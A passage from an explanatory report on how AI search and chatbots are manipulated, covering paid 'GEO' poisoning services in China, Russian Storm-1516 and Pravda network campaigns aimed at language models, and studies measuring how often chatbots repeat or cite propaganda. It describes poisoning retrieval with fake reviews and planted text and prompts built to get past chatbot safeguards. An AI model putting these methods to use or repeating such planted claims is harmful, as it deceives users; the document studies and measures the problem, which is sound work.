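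An instruction like this deceives people by making an advertisement look like the assistant's own judgement, even if it contains no false statement. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and the results varied between assistants. The company has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce several of the reported problems.

Google now lists attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, and sites that break its rules may drop in the rankings or disappear from them. PPC Land (2026) reports that this wording dates from May 2026 and applies existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. The policy forbids mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings, even if every sentence on them is true. Google therefore has to judge intent, which it can only infer from outward signs such as hundreds of near-identical pages.

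### Recommendations for sale

China has some of the best-documented cases of companies selling this kind of manipulation. On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed how an industry insider had used commercial GEO software to promote the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, the software automatically published fake expert reviews, industry rankings and customer feedback. Two chatbots then ranked the Apollo-9 among the top choices. The software's operator said on hidden camera that people in his industry were "basically poisoning" AI.

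The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that one chatbot praised the tracker's "black hole-level battery life". Three days after the first recommendation, several AI products were suggesting the tracker, according to China Media Project (2026).

CCTV's demonstration is more worrying than the hot dog story because people had asked about fitness trackers in general, a subject with plenty of genuine pages, and the fake reviews still appeared in the answers. But CCTV did not name the chatbots, and although its demonstration shows that the method can work, it doesn't show how often.

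*GEOHunter* (2026) maps a Chinese network of 1,985 accounts that had published 466,357 promotional items, about 235 each, mostly for ordinary products and services. On the network's main accounts on the video site Bilibili, ranked lists grew from 16% of items in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI assistants began to search the web. Most of the change came from new accounts. The timing suggests that the network was adapting to AI search, but the study counted promotions, many of which may have been true.

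*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* reports a test purchase of one of these services. Within an hour, an AI search product cited a page the seller had published, and its answer included distinctive details that had never appeared before the purchase. A single purchase can't show how often these services work.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a similar result from a 2025 study by Nestaas and others. In that study, manipulative text on web pages raised the share of AI answers recommending a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The survey adds that the AI products have changed since the study.

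A misleading recommendation for a share could cost someone their savings, whereas one for a fitness tracker might cost a buyer $50. Caixin Global (2026) warns that investors are moving from reading companies' filings to asking chatbots, which gives manipulators a reason to plant false information about those companies.

### One story on many websites

Propagandists can use the same weakness for political ends. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, has spread invented stories since 2023. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, analysed 77 of its campaigns up to March 2025. Their main purpose seems to have been to discredit Ukraine's government so that Western countries would stop sending aid. In *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry accuses Russia of creating Storm-1516.

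The operation often starts with a video, sometimes a deepfake, sometimes one with amateur actors. Websites that pose as local newspapers report the story, other sites and social media accounts copy it, and eventually someone well known may repeat it. Sadeghi gives the example of false claims that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had spent Western aid on luxuries such as the superyacht My Legacy. Members of the US Congress repeated stories of this kind.

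Naming a particular yacht makes the story more convincing, and it also creates a data void, because few reliable pages are likely to mention Zelensky and My Legacy together.

The copies matter because people reasonably trust a story more when several sources confirm it. Suppose the odds that a story is true start at 1 to 10, and a newspaper is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If three newspapers investigate separately and all report it, each report multiplies the odds by four, raising them to 64 to 10, or a probability of about 86%. If two of the three copied the first, the odds rise only to 4 to 10, or about 29%. A reader or language model that mistakes the copies for separate investigations will be far too confident in the story. In the experiment with conflicting tables, models made much the same mistake by siding with whatever text appeared twice.

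Storm-1516 has also put real journalists' names and photographs on articles on fake news sites without the journalists' knowledge, according to The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation*. This could make the articles more credible to human readers, and more likely to be used in AI search answers if models favour familiar names, as they seemed to do with brands.

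EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, says that politicians who repeat the stories do so "unwittingly or opportunistically". A chatbot that finds a politician's statement about the yacht cannot reliably tell whether the politician believes it.

### Instructions left in the text

The people behind a campaign sometimes accidentally leave evidence of how they produced it. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to Storm-1516. On 50 of the sites, they found traces of the language model that had written the articles, such as stray English phrases or comments on its instructions.

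In one article, the model left a ten-point checklist of what it had done. It had reworded an existing article, condemned the French and Ukrainian presidents, described Vladimir Putin favourably, and removed all references to other media. Removing those references makes a copy look like original reporting because it takes away the clues to where the story came from.

The other articles fit the checklist. About 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in a sample from the ordinary French press. Ten percent of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the press sample. The instructions may have varied, since only one complete checklist turned up, but that checklist is unusually direct evidence of intent. Without it, a reader would have seen only an opinionated article with few sources, which an honest but careless writer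 could also have produced.

It is less clear whether Storm-1516 set out to influence chatbots. In July 2024, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the operation's stories about 32% of the time, and some treated fake newspapers such as the "Boston Times" as real. The test used stories already known to be false, and the models tested are now old. Sadeghi suggests that such stories can reach chatbots simply because so many websites copy them. LLM grooming, by contrast, means publishing in bulk so that language models will absorb or retrieve the content. Sadeghi's example is another Russian operation, the Pravda network.

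John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that he supported the Storm-1516 operation and that the EU sanctioned him that December for running fake websites. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that Russian military intelligence paid for the operation's servers and AI tools, a claim that needs independent confirmation because Ukraine is at war with Russia.

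### The growth of AI-written news sites

Storm-1516 created about 300 websites in 2025, according to research by the security company Recorded Future described in *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* (Apostol, 2025). Odessa Journal reports that NewsGuard counted only 24 major false claims from the operation that year, though this was more than the 15 from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. Inventing a story still takes some thought, but a language model can rewrite it for another website in seconds.

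Most AI-written news sites may have nothing to do with governments. Sadeghi (2026), in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, reports that NewsGuard's list of sites publishing AI-generated news with little human oversight had grown from about 2,000 to more than 3,000 by March 2026. The list includes only sites NewsGuard has found, so some of the growth may come from better detection. It also doesn't show how many of the sites' operators mean to deceive anyone. An operator who publishes machine-written news for advertising money may never check whether the stories are true, and could copy a Storm-1516 story without knowing where it came from.

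False claims can also spread from chatbots back to the media. NewsGuard has found Russian and Chinese state media quoting chatbot answers to support claims that had little other evidence. If a chatbot's answer came from propaganda, quoting it makes the propaganda look independently confirmed.

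## Have propaganda campaigns changed what AI search tells people?

AI search tools sometimes repeat Russian propaganda, mainly when someone asks about an obscure story that reliable outlets have not covered. The largest test so far found that fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even on subjects the Kremlin was promoting. Other studies report figures from 5% to about 70%, which vary largely because the studies asked different questions and counted different things. There is little evidence that flooding the web with articles has changed AI answers more broadly.

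### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, according to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites, of which around 40 are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The Australian university UTS (2025) cites a count of about 182 domains across 74 countries.

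The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Pulse-Z cites a lower estimate of about 6,000 a day for that year, with output later rising to as many as 23,000 a day. The sites can publish this much because they copy and translate existing material and do no reporting.

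Little effort seems to have gone into attracting readers to the network's sites, which Resilience Media describes as clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate. The LLM-grooming hypothesis is that the network is aimed at AI systems rather than people. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that this was probably the case, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

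The hypothesis infers a purpose from the sites' poor design, and there are other possible explanations. The operators may simply be careless, or they may want a large number of articles to show to whoever pays them. Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, according to research cited by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

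John Mark Dougan's Moscow talk showed that some Russian propagandists want to influence AI. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents with a plan to shape what AI systems will later learn about the war in Ukraine and Western support for it. Neither the talk nor the documents show that such a plan has worked.

### Training data and live search

Propaganda can get into an AI answer through the model's training data or through a live web search.

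The false claim that Zelensky banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, could reach AI answers through training data or web search. If a developer collected thousands of copies of the story for training, the finished model might repeat the claim on its own months later, without a link. A chatbot with web search could repeat it within hours of publication, but only if its search picked a page with the story, and it would probably show a link.

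Most studies of propaganda in AI answers test chatbots that can search the web, so the links in the answers are evidence of what live search retrieves. A false answer without a propaganda link is harder to explain, because it could come from training data, another web page or a hallucination. To test the effect of training data, researchers need to control the text a model receives or use a model without web access.

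In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese state media with a public collection of training text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched material coordinated by the Chinese state. They then trained Llama 2, an open model, further on state media, and its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. News scripted by the state had a larger effect than other state media, which had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese text, according to CSMaP, a New York University research centre.

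This experiment is strong evidence that state media can influence a model through training, because the researchers chose what the model was trained on. It isn't evidence of grooming, because Chinese state media have a large domestic audience and other websites copy them widely. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments are deliberately trying to influence models. Nobody has run a similar experiment with articles from the Pravda network.

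Newer models still memorize a lot of state media. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later found that they complete distinctive phrases from state media much more often than the models in the original study did. However, a model can memorize a phrase without giving answers that support it.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the Pravda network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. That figure made the network widely known.

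About seven weeks after the NewsGuard report, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five were about claims from that report, including the one about Truth Social. Five others were about details that appeared almost only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The last three covered well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

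The chatbots supported a false claim in only 21 answers (5%) and cited a Pravda site in 34 (8%). Just four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the others treated the claim as unverified or as disinformation, but about a third of them presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap between 5% and 33%. The five NewsGuard questions produced 160 answers, so even if all 21 false answers came from them, the rate would be only 13%. The wording probably matters too, because Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, whereas they say NewsGuard used prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Publicity around NewsGuard's report may also have given the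 chatbots new pages debunking the claims.

The 5% figure is uncertain because it comes from so few questions. If one chatbot had got one more question wrong every time, it would have been about 7%.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a larger test of claims from one source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenary force, founded the group, which poses as a human rights organisation and is under EU and US sanctions. One of its claims is that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). The researchers tested five models on 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, in English, French and German.

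Miller (2026), who led the research, reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of the 3,000 answers served the foundation's purposes. These include answers that endorsed its reporting and answers that treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Nilsson-Julien adds that 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

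These results may not apply to the chatbots most people use. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had tested a model that was available only to software developers and that the company has since retired.

The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) study *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The study deliberately chose topics that pro-Kremlin sites cover and mainstream outlets barely mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, but an answer could count as repeating a claim even if it warned the reader about it. The table shows the results for all 128 answers from each model, calculated from GDI's percentages.

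| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Attributed it to a source without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. GDI says it had not. Claude reported the Russian Defence Ministry's claim but added that it could find no independent confirmation, which seems reasonable given how little information was available. Mistral answered "yes" without a caveat. When the researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to treating the capture as fact.

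GDI's figures show how badly AI search can do on the topics where it is most vulnerable. For a broader estimate, Greene and Shapiro wrote software to generate questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine (*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, 2026). They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

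*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time when the questions came from propaganda, and less often when they came from the news. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view of an event, they questioned it more than half the time, but in a substantial minority of these cases a reader would see that view without any correction.

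This is the best available estimate for questions about the war in general, because the researchers used thousands of questions and did not pick them by hand. Results on a few obscure stories could still be much worse than the average.

### How often they cite state media

An answer can cite Russian state media without repeating a falsehood, for example by linking to a government statement when someone asks for Russia's position. Studies that count links therefore measure exposure to these outlets, not how often answers repeat falsehoods.

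The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that 18% of the 300 answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24% for requests for material to support such a view. One such request was for a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians.

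A user who makes a request like this may want Russian sources, so the 11% figure for neutral questions is a better guide to what people see when they aren't looking for propaganda.

Only two links in the ISD test led to the Pravda network. Smaller tests have also found Pravda links. In *Experiment* (2025), by the Latvian newsroom Re:Baltica, Claude listed two Pravda articles among its sources and Grok listed one. But overt state media such as RT and Sputnik seem to appear in AI answers far more often than the covert Pravda network.

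Counting links can also miss propaganda that other websites republish. In the ISD test, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had republished, alongside reliable sources on alleged Ukrainian war crimes. Someone who knew to avoid RT might not have recognised the article as RT's.

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, is much more alarming. It reports that major AI platforms cited propaganda most of the time when asked about international conflicts. FDD is also concerned about state media from Qatar, Turkey and China, so its result can't be compared with counts of Russian sources alone.

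In NPR's test with NewsGuard, Huo found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. AI search may therefore have inherited this problem from ordinary search.

### Differences between languages

People who ask in Russian see far more state-linked sources than people who ask in English or Latvian. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, who work with a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the Russian answers, 34.6% included sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% of the English answers and 4.0% of the Latvian ones.

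Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority, so the difference affects many voters. The answers were generally factual, but a person who asked in Russian how the election worked might have been given a link to a Russian state news agency, usually with no mention of who owned it.

Most of this effect is probably not specific to Latvia. In a comparison around the 2026 Swedish election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources. The researchers think Latvia's Russian-language media, which Moscow has long tried to influence, made the problem worse there.

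The ISD test found that language made little difference. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 in French and German. ISD did not test Russian, so its result is consistent with the earlier finding if the gap is mainly between Russian and other languages.

Russian-language web pages are a likely source of propaganda in AI search answers. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 pages that four ordinary search engines returned in January 2024 for queries about pro-Kremlin narratives. Of the Russian pages, 36% supported the narrative in question, compared with 20% of the English pages and 8% of the Hindi ones. These rates are probably higher than in everyday searching, because about half of the queries used propaganda wording and one of the search engines was Russia's Yandex. The gap between languages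 still suggests that an AI tool searching in Russian has worse material to choose from than one searching in English or Hindi.

Training data can add to the difference. Waight and colleagues found that state media influenced models most when people asked questions in the language those media use. CSMaP reports that in one comparison, people judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government than its English answer 75.3% of the time.

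The effect of a model's training can be hard to predict. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four related models without web access on ten disputed claims about Ukraine. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. A government that commissions a model in its own language can't assume the model will resist a neighbour's propaganda.

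### Why the results differ so much

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Claim repeated | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, mostly on narrow claims | Claim supported | 5% |
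| Miller | Claims from one sanctioned group | Claim endorsed, repeated or treated as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI | Topics chosen as data voids | Claim repeated, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Thousands, from propaganda and news | Agreement with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions on the war in Ukraine | Russian state-linked source cited | 18% |
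| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Hostile-state source cited | 4.0% to 34.6%, by language |

The choice of questions alone can greatly change a chatbot's measured failure rate. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in half of its answers about obscure stories and 2% of its other answers. Its failure rate would be about 31% on a test where 60% of the questions were about obscure stories, but about 4% if only 5% were. Both figures would be accurate for the questions used, but neither would be a good estimate for everyday use unless the test's mix of questions resembled what people really ask.

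Which model looks safer also depends on whether a study counts false answers or links to Pravda sites. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited one but rarely supported the false claims.

Greene and Shapiro found similar differences among newer models. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view when presenting it, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. A single ranking of chatbots by their resistance to propaganda would not show these differences.

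Researchers also have to decide how to count answers that are partly right. Huo describes a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The caveat that it couldn't find official confirmation didn't appear until the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count answers like this as debunking the claim, which seems right, since many people read only the first lines of an answer.

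By NPR's standard, the six chatbots debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries on search pages varied more. Google's debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to, so someone who typed the same question into both could have received opposite answers.

### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite the Pravda network because some topics are data voids, not because grooming has worked. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in none of the 96 answers about well-known claims, 14 of the 160 answers to the NewsGuard questions, and 20 of the 160 answers to the most specific questions. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared for all kinds of questions.

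This is good evidence that the network has not changed AI answers across the board. It is weaker evidence about live search, where successful grooming could produce the same pattern. A network that republishes everything would turn up mostly on topics nobody else had covered, whether or not anyone planned it. This lack of other coverage, called a data void, explains how a bad page gets into an answer. Grooming is one possible reason someone published the page.

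Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. But copying is so easy that the operators may not need to target obscure topics, because a few of their millions of articles will happen to be the only ones on their subject.

Propagandists can also create a data void by inventing an event. Russian sources claimed a capture of Volnoye that never happened, and because mainstream reporters hadn't covered it, a search for it led to those sources. The void may close once reporters or fact-checkers respond. In June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets falsely accused Ukraine of shelling one of its own historic monasteries. Journalists and fact-checkers had time to reply before NPR tested six chatbots in mid-July, and all six rejected the claim, even though the question assumed it was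 true. Riddle, which publishes analysis of Russia, suggests that false stories do best on obscure topics until they attract enough attention for someone to rebut them.

Huo cites a working paper in which Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

Data voids do not explain the Latvian results, in which hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to such sources. A simpler explanation is that AI search tools often treat Russian state media as ordinary news outlets. FDD points out that state media are free to read, while many leading newspapers charge for access or block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. A search tool may therefore be unable to use the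 best article on a subject.

Citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the Latvian election, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that coordinated interference was not the main cause of them. This makes a last-minute campaign unlikely but doesn't rule out a long-running one, since a network that publishes thousands of articles every day would have a steady effect.

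The Demos researchers make the strongest case for deliberate manipulation of live search. Miller reports that the AI answers cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links, which made one source look like many. This could work because models in earlier experiments often chose whichever claim appeared twice. Miller also reports that, of the foundation's web pages the team checked, 98% let AI programs copy unlimited text.

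That second finding is weak evidence of intent. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, points out that a common website plugin adds the same setting automatically, and that Demos's own page about the report has it too. It also argues that the test can't show whether the models got the foundation's claims from search or from training.

To show that a campaign has changed AI answers, researchers would need to know what the answers would have been without it. They could ask the same questions before and after a false story appears, or remove the campaign's pages from the search and ask again. GDI tried a small version of the second test by blocking 191 sites. Blocking them did not clearly change how often Claude agreed with the claims, but the test compared only 34 pairs of answers and could easily have missed a real effect.

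### How many people does this affect?

None of these studies measured how many real users ask such questions. Google told NPR that the queries in its test were "rare" and did not represent normal use. This is plausible, but Google did not publish supporting figures, and outsiders can't check the claim without its search records. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies release summaries of how people use their chatbots, which would help settle the question.

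Even rare questions can add up. If one Google search in a million resembled those in the tests, people would make about 14,000 such searches a day. If fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the Kremlin, as in the study by Greene and Shapiro, Google would give fewer than 1,400 misleading answers a day worldwide. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the true share could be many times higher or lower.

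The studies also did not test whether people believe the answers. Experiments on other subjects found that people usually accept wrong answers from AI. But someone who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery has probably already heard the false story, so a false answer might only confirm what they think, while a correct one might change their mind. Since chatbots debunk such stories more often than they repeat them, they could reduce belief in propaganda overall.

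The effect of citing state media in a correct answer is even less clear. A Latvian voter who sees a Russian state agency cited beside accurate information about the election may trust the agency more the next time it reports on the war. Researchers could test this by showing people the same correct answer with different sources, then asking them to judge a false story from the state agency.

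## What makes people rely on answers only when they should?

A good safeguard makes people less likely to accept wrong answers without making them less likely to accept right ones. Making people suspicious of every answer fails this test. Suppose an AI tool gets 91 of 100 questions right, and a warning cuts people's acceptance of right and wrong answers alike from 80% to 40%. The warning stops them from accepting about 4 wrong answers, but also about 36 right ones. A better warning would single out the answers most likely to be wrong.

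### Colouring the doubtful parts

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people in the United States choose between pairs of SUVs using an AI search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text, another saw the tool's less certain measurements in red, and a third also saw the more certain ones in green.

The colours came from the probabilities that the model gives to each piece of text it might write next. If the tool wrote that a vehicle had 47.2 cubic feet of cargo space, the researchers looked up the probability the model had given to "47" and showed the number in red if that probability was 50% or less.

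| Display | Correct on the hard task | Average searches on the hard task | Reliability rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 | 4.0 |

All three groups did about equally well on the two easy tasks, so the colours did not put people off good answers. The colours worked mainly by prompting people to search again. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the hard task, compared with 5 of 24 on the easy task before it. Without colours, only 2 of 19 followed up on either task.

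Following up was unusually useful in this experiment. The researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first search of the hard task, so anyone who asked again would probably get the right answer. Even with this help, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong vehicle. A real search engine may repeat its mistake when asked again, which could look like confirmation.

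Li and Aral had less encouraging results. In their experiment, 817 people read AI answers with coloured statements. Green meant Google had found similar content on the web, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. On average, people trusted coloured answers 0.16 points less than plain ones on a seven-point scale, and were 0.18 points less willing to share them.

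Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high confidence (green) or low confidence (orange). But nobody saw green alone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing high confidence. People trusted answers with orange alone 0.34 points less than answers with both colours. If they saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by roughly 0.33 points, while both colours together barely changed it.

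The two experiments are compatible because the SUV experiment measured decisions and Li and Aral's measured stated trust. People choosing SUVs rated the coloured tool almost as reliable as the plain one, but they double-checked the red numbers. Li and Aral's participants had less opportunity to act on their doubts, because the coloured answers came without links. Those who saw coloured answers spent about five seconds less on each page than those who saw plain ones, whereas people choosing SUVs with the coloured tool spent longer on the hard task.

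Lower trust may also have been the right response. Li and Aral marked in orange the claims that had conflicting evidence online, and some of those claims probably deserved less trust. The experiment did not measure whether people got better at telling true statements from false ones.

Highlighting can help only if the colours fall on the right statements. Li and Aral picked the statements by hand, which a search engine could not do for millions of answers. Spatharioti and colleagues used the model's probabilities, but they warn that these probabilities do not match its errors perfectly. A check against the web would turn a false claim green if many sites had copied it.

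The benefit also depends on what people do with the signal. Suppose nine of 100 answers are wrong, and the tool marks 15 answers as doubtful, of which six are wrong and nine are right. Checking the 15 marked answers could catch six errors, while checking all 100 could catch nine. But someone who rejected all the marked answers without checking them would lose more right answers than wrong ones.

Aral and colleagues recommend confidence highlighting, along with badges on claims that reputable sources dispute. They cite the SUV experiments as evidence that such signals reduce over-reliance "without sacrificing speed". But people who saw colours took longer on the hard task, which is probably why more of them got it right.

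User ratings look less promising. Li and Aral told some people that a certain percentage of users had found an answer helpful, but chose the percentage at random. People trusted answers with low percentages 0.21 points less than answers with high ones. Real ratings might not be a much better guide to accuracy, since people who have believed a wrong answer may well rate it as helpful.

### Helping people check

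Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared three aids for checking AI answers. They asked 162 people in the United States to review 15 answers that an AI had drawn from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. For example, one article described a Scottish project to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, but a false answer placed the study in Alberta, Canada.

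Each person had one aid throughout: access to the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or an explanation written by AI. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers, calculated from the study's averages assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
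|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the difference in over-reliance was large. Because most of the answers were right, people who accepted nearly everything still scored well. Those with an AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those with the full article. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, though they didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other aids.

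The three paragraphs cut checking time by more than a quarter. People who had them accepted both right and wrong answers about seven percentage points less often than people with the full article, so they were more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong.

The AI explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes pointed out the error instead. But participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to mistake a defence of the answer for an independent review. An AI that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm. Irons and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can reduce over-reliance without eliminating it.

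The choice of aid mattered most for lists and summaries. People judged single facts, such as the location of a study, about equally well whether they had the full article, three paragraphs, or an AI explanation. For longer answers, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article judged more accurately than those with an AI explanation. They also did somewhat better than those with three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. A few paragraphs may leave out something that a summary depends on. This is a concern for search because AI Overviews usually combine many claims.

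These people checked answers because that was their task. In everyday searching, few people open even one source, so they may not use even a good checking aid.

### Telling and asking

AI could instead teach people to spot falsehoods for themselves. Rani and colleagues tested this at MIT with 67 people who completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web, then judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

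Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When they were initially wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and when they were initially right, they kept their answer in 99%. The researchers had removed the six items out of 55 that the chatbot misjudged, so this apparently ideal reliance was not tested against wrong advice.

The improvement did not carry over to new items. When people judged these on their own, straight after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the drop came from people failing to recognise fakes.

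*The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, an MIT article by Conner-Simons, describes this as a fall from "before the study started", but both measurements came after people had used the chatbot. At the start of each session, before any help, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, which could easily be due to chance. People may have been tired or temporarily dependent on the chatbot, and no comparison group did the same tasks without AI. The study is weak evidence that AI damages people's judgement, but it suggests that being corrected three times over a month doesn't teach people to manage without AI.

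The chatbot was instructed to persuade, so it often told people the answer and argued for it. Rani and colleagues found that people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes alone afterwards. While the chatbot was helping, more guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, though not significantly so. Conner-Simons reports that Valdemar Danry, one of the study's leaders, called the choice between telling and asking "very much a trade-off between speed and effort".

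The case for asking guiding questions is plausible but not well tested. The researchers sorted the conversations by 21 strategies, enough that one of the strategies could easily show a link this strong by chance. People who got more guiding questions were also better at spotting fakes before the chatbot helped them, so their skill may have shaped the conversation. An experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot that tells or one that asks would settle this.

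Even if asking works, it wouldn't suit most searches. Someone looking up a museum's opening hours just needs the answer. For important decisions about health, money or law, Aral and colleagues suggest a simpler "two-click rule" of opening at least two primary sources behind an AI answer. They did not test the rule, and it would fail if both pages had copied the same mistake.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

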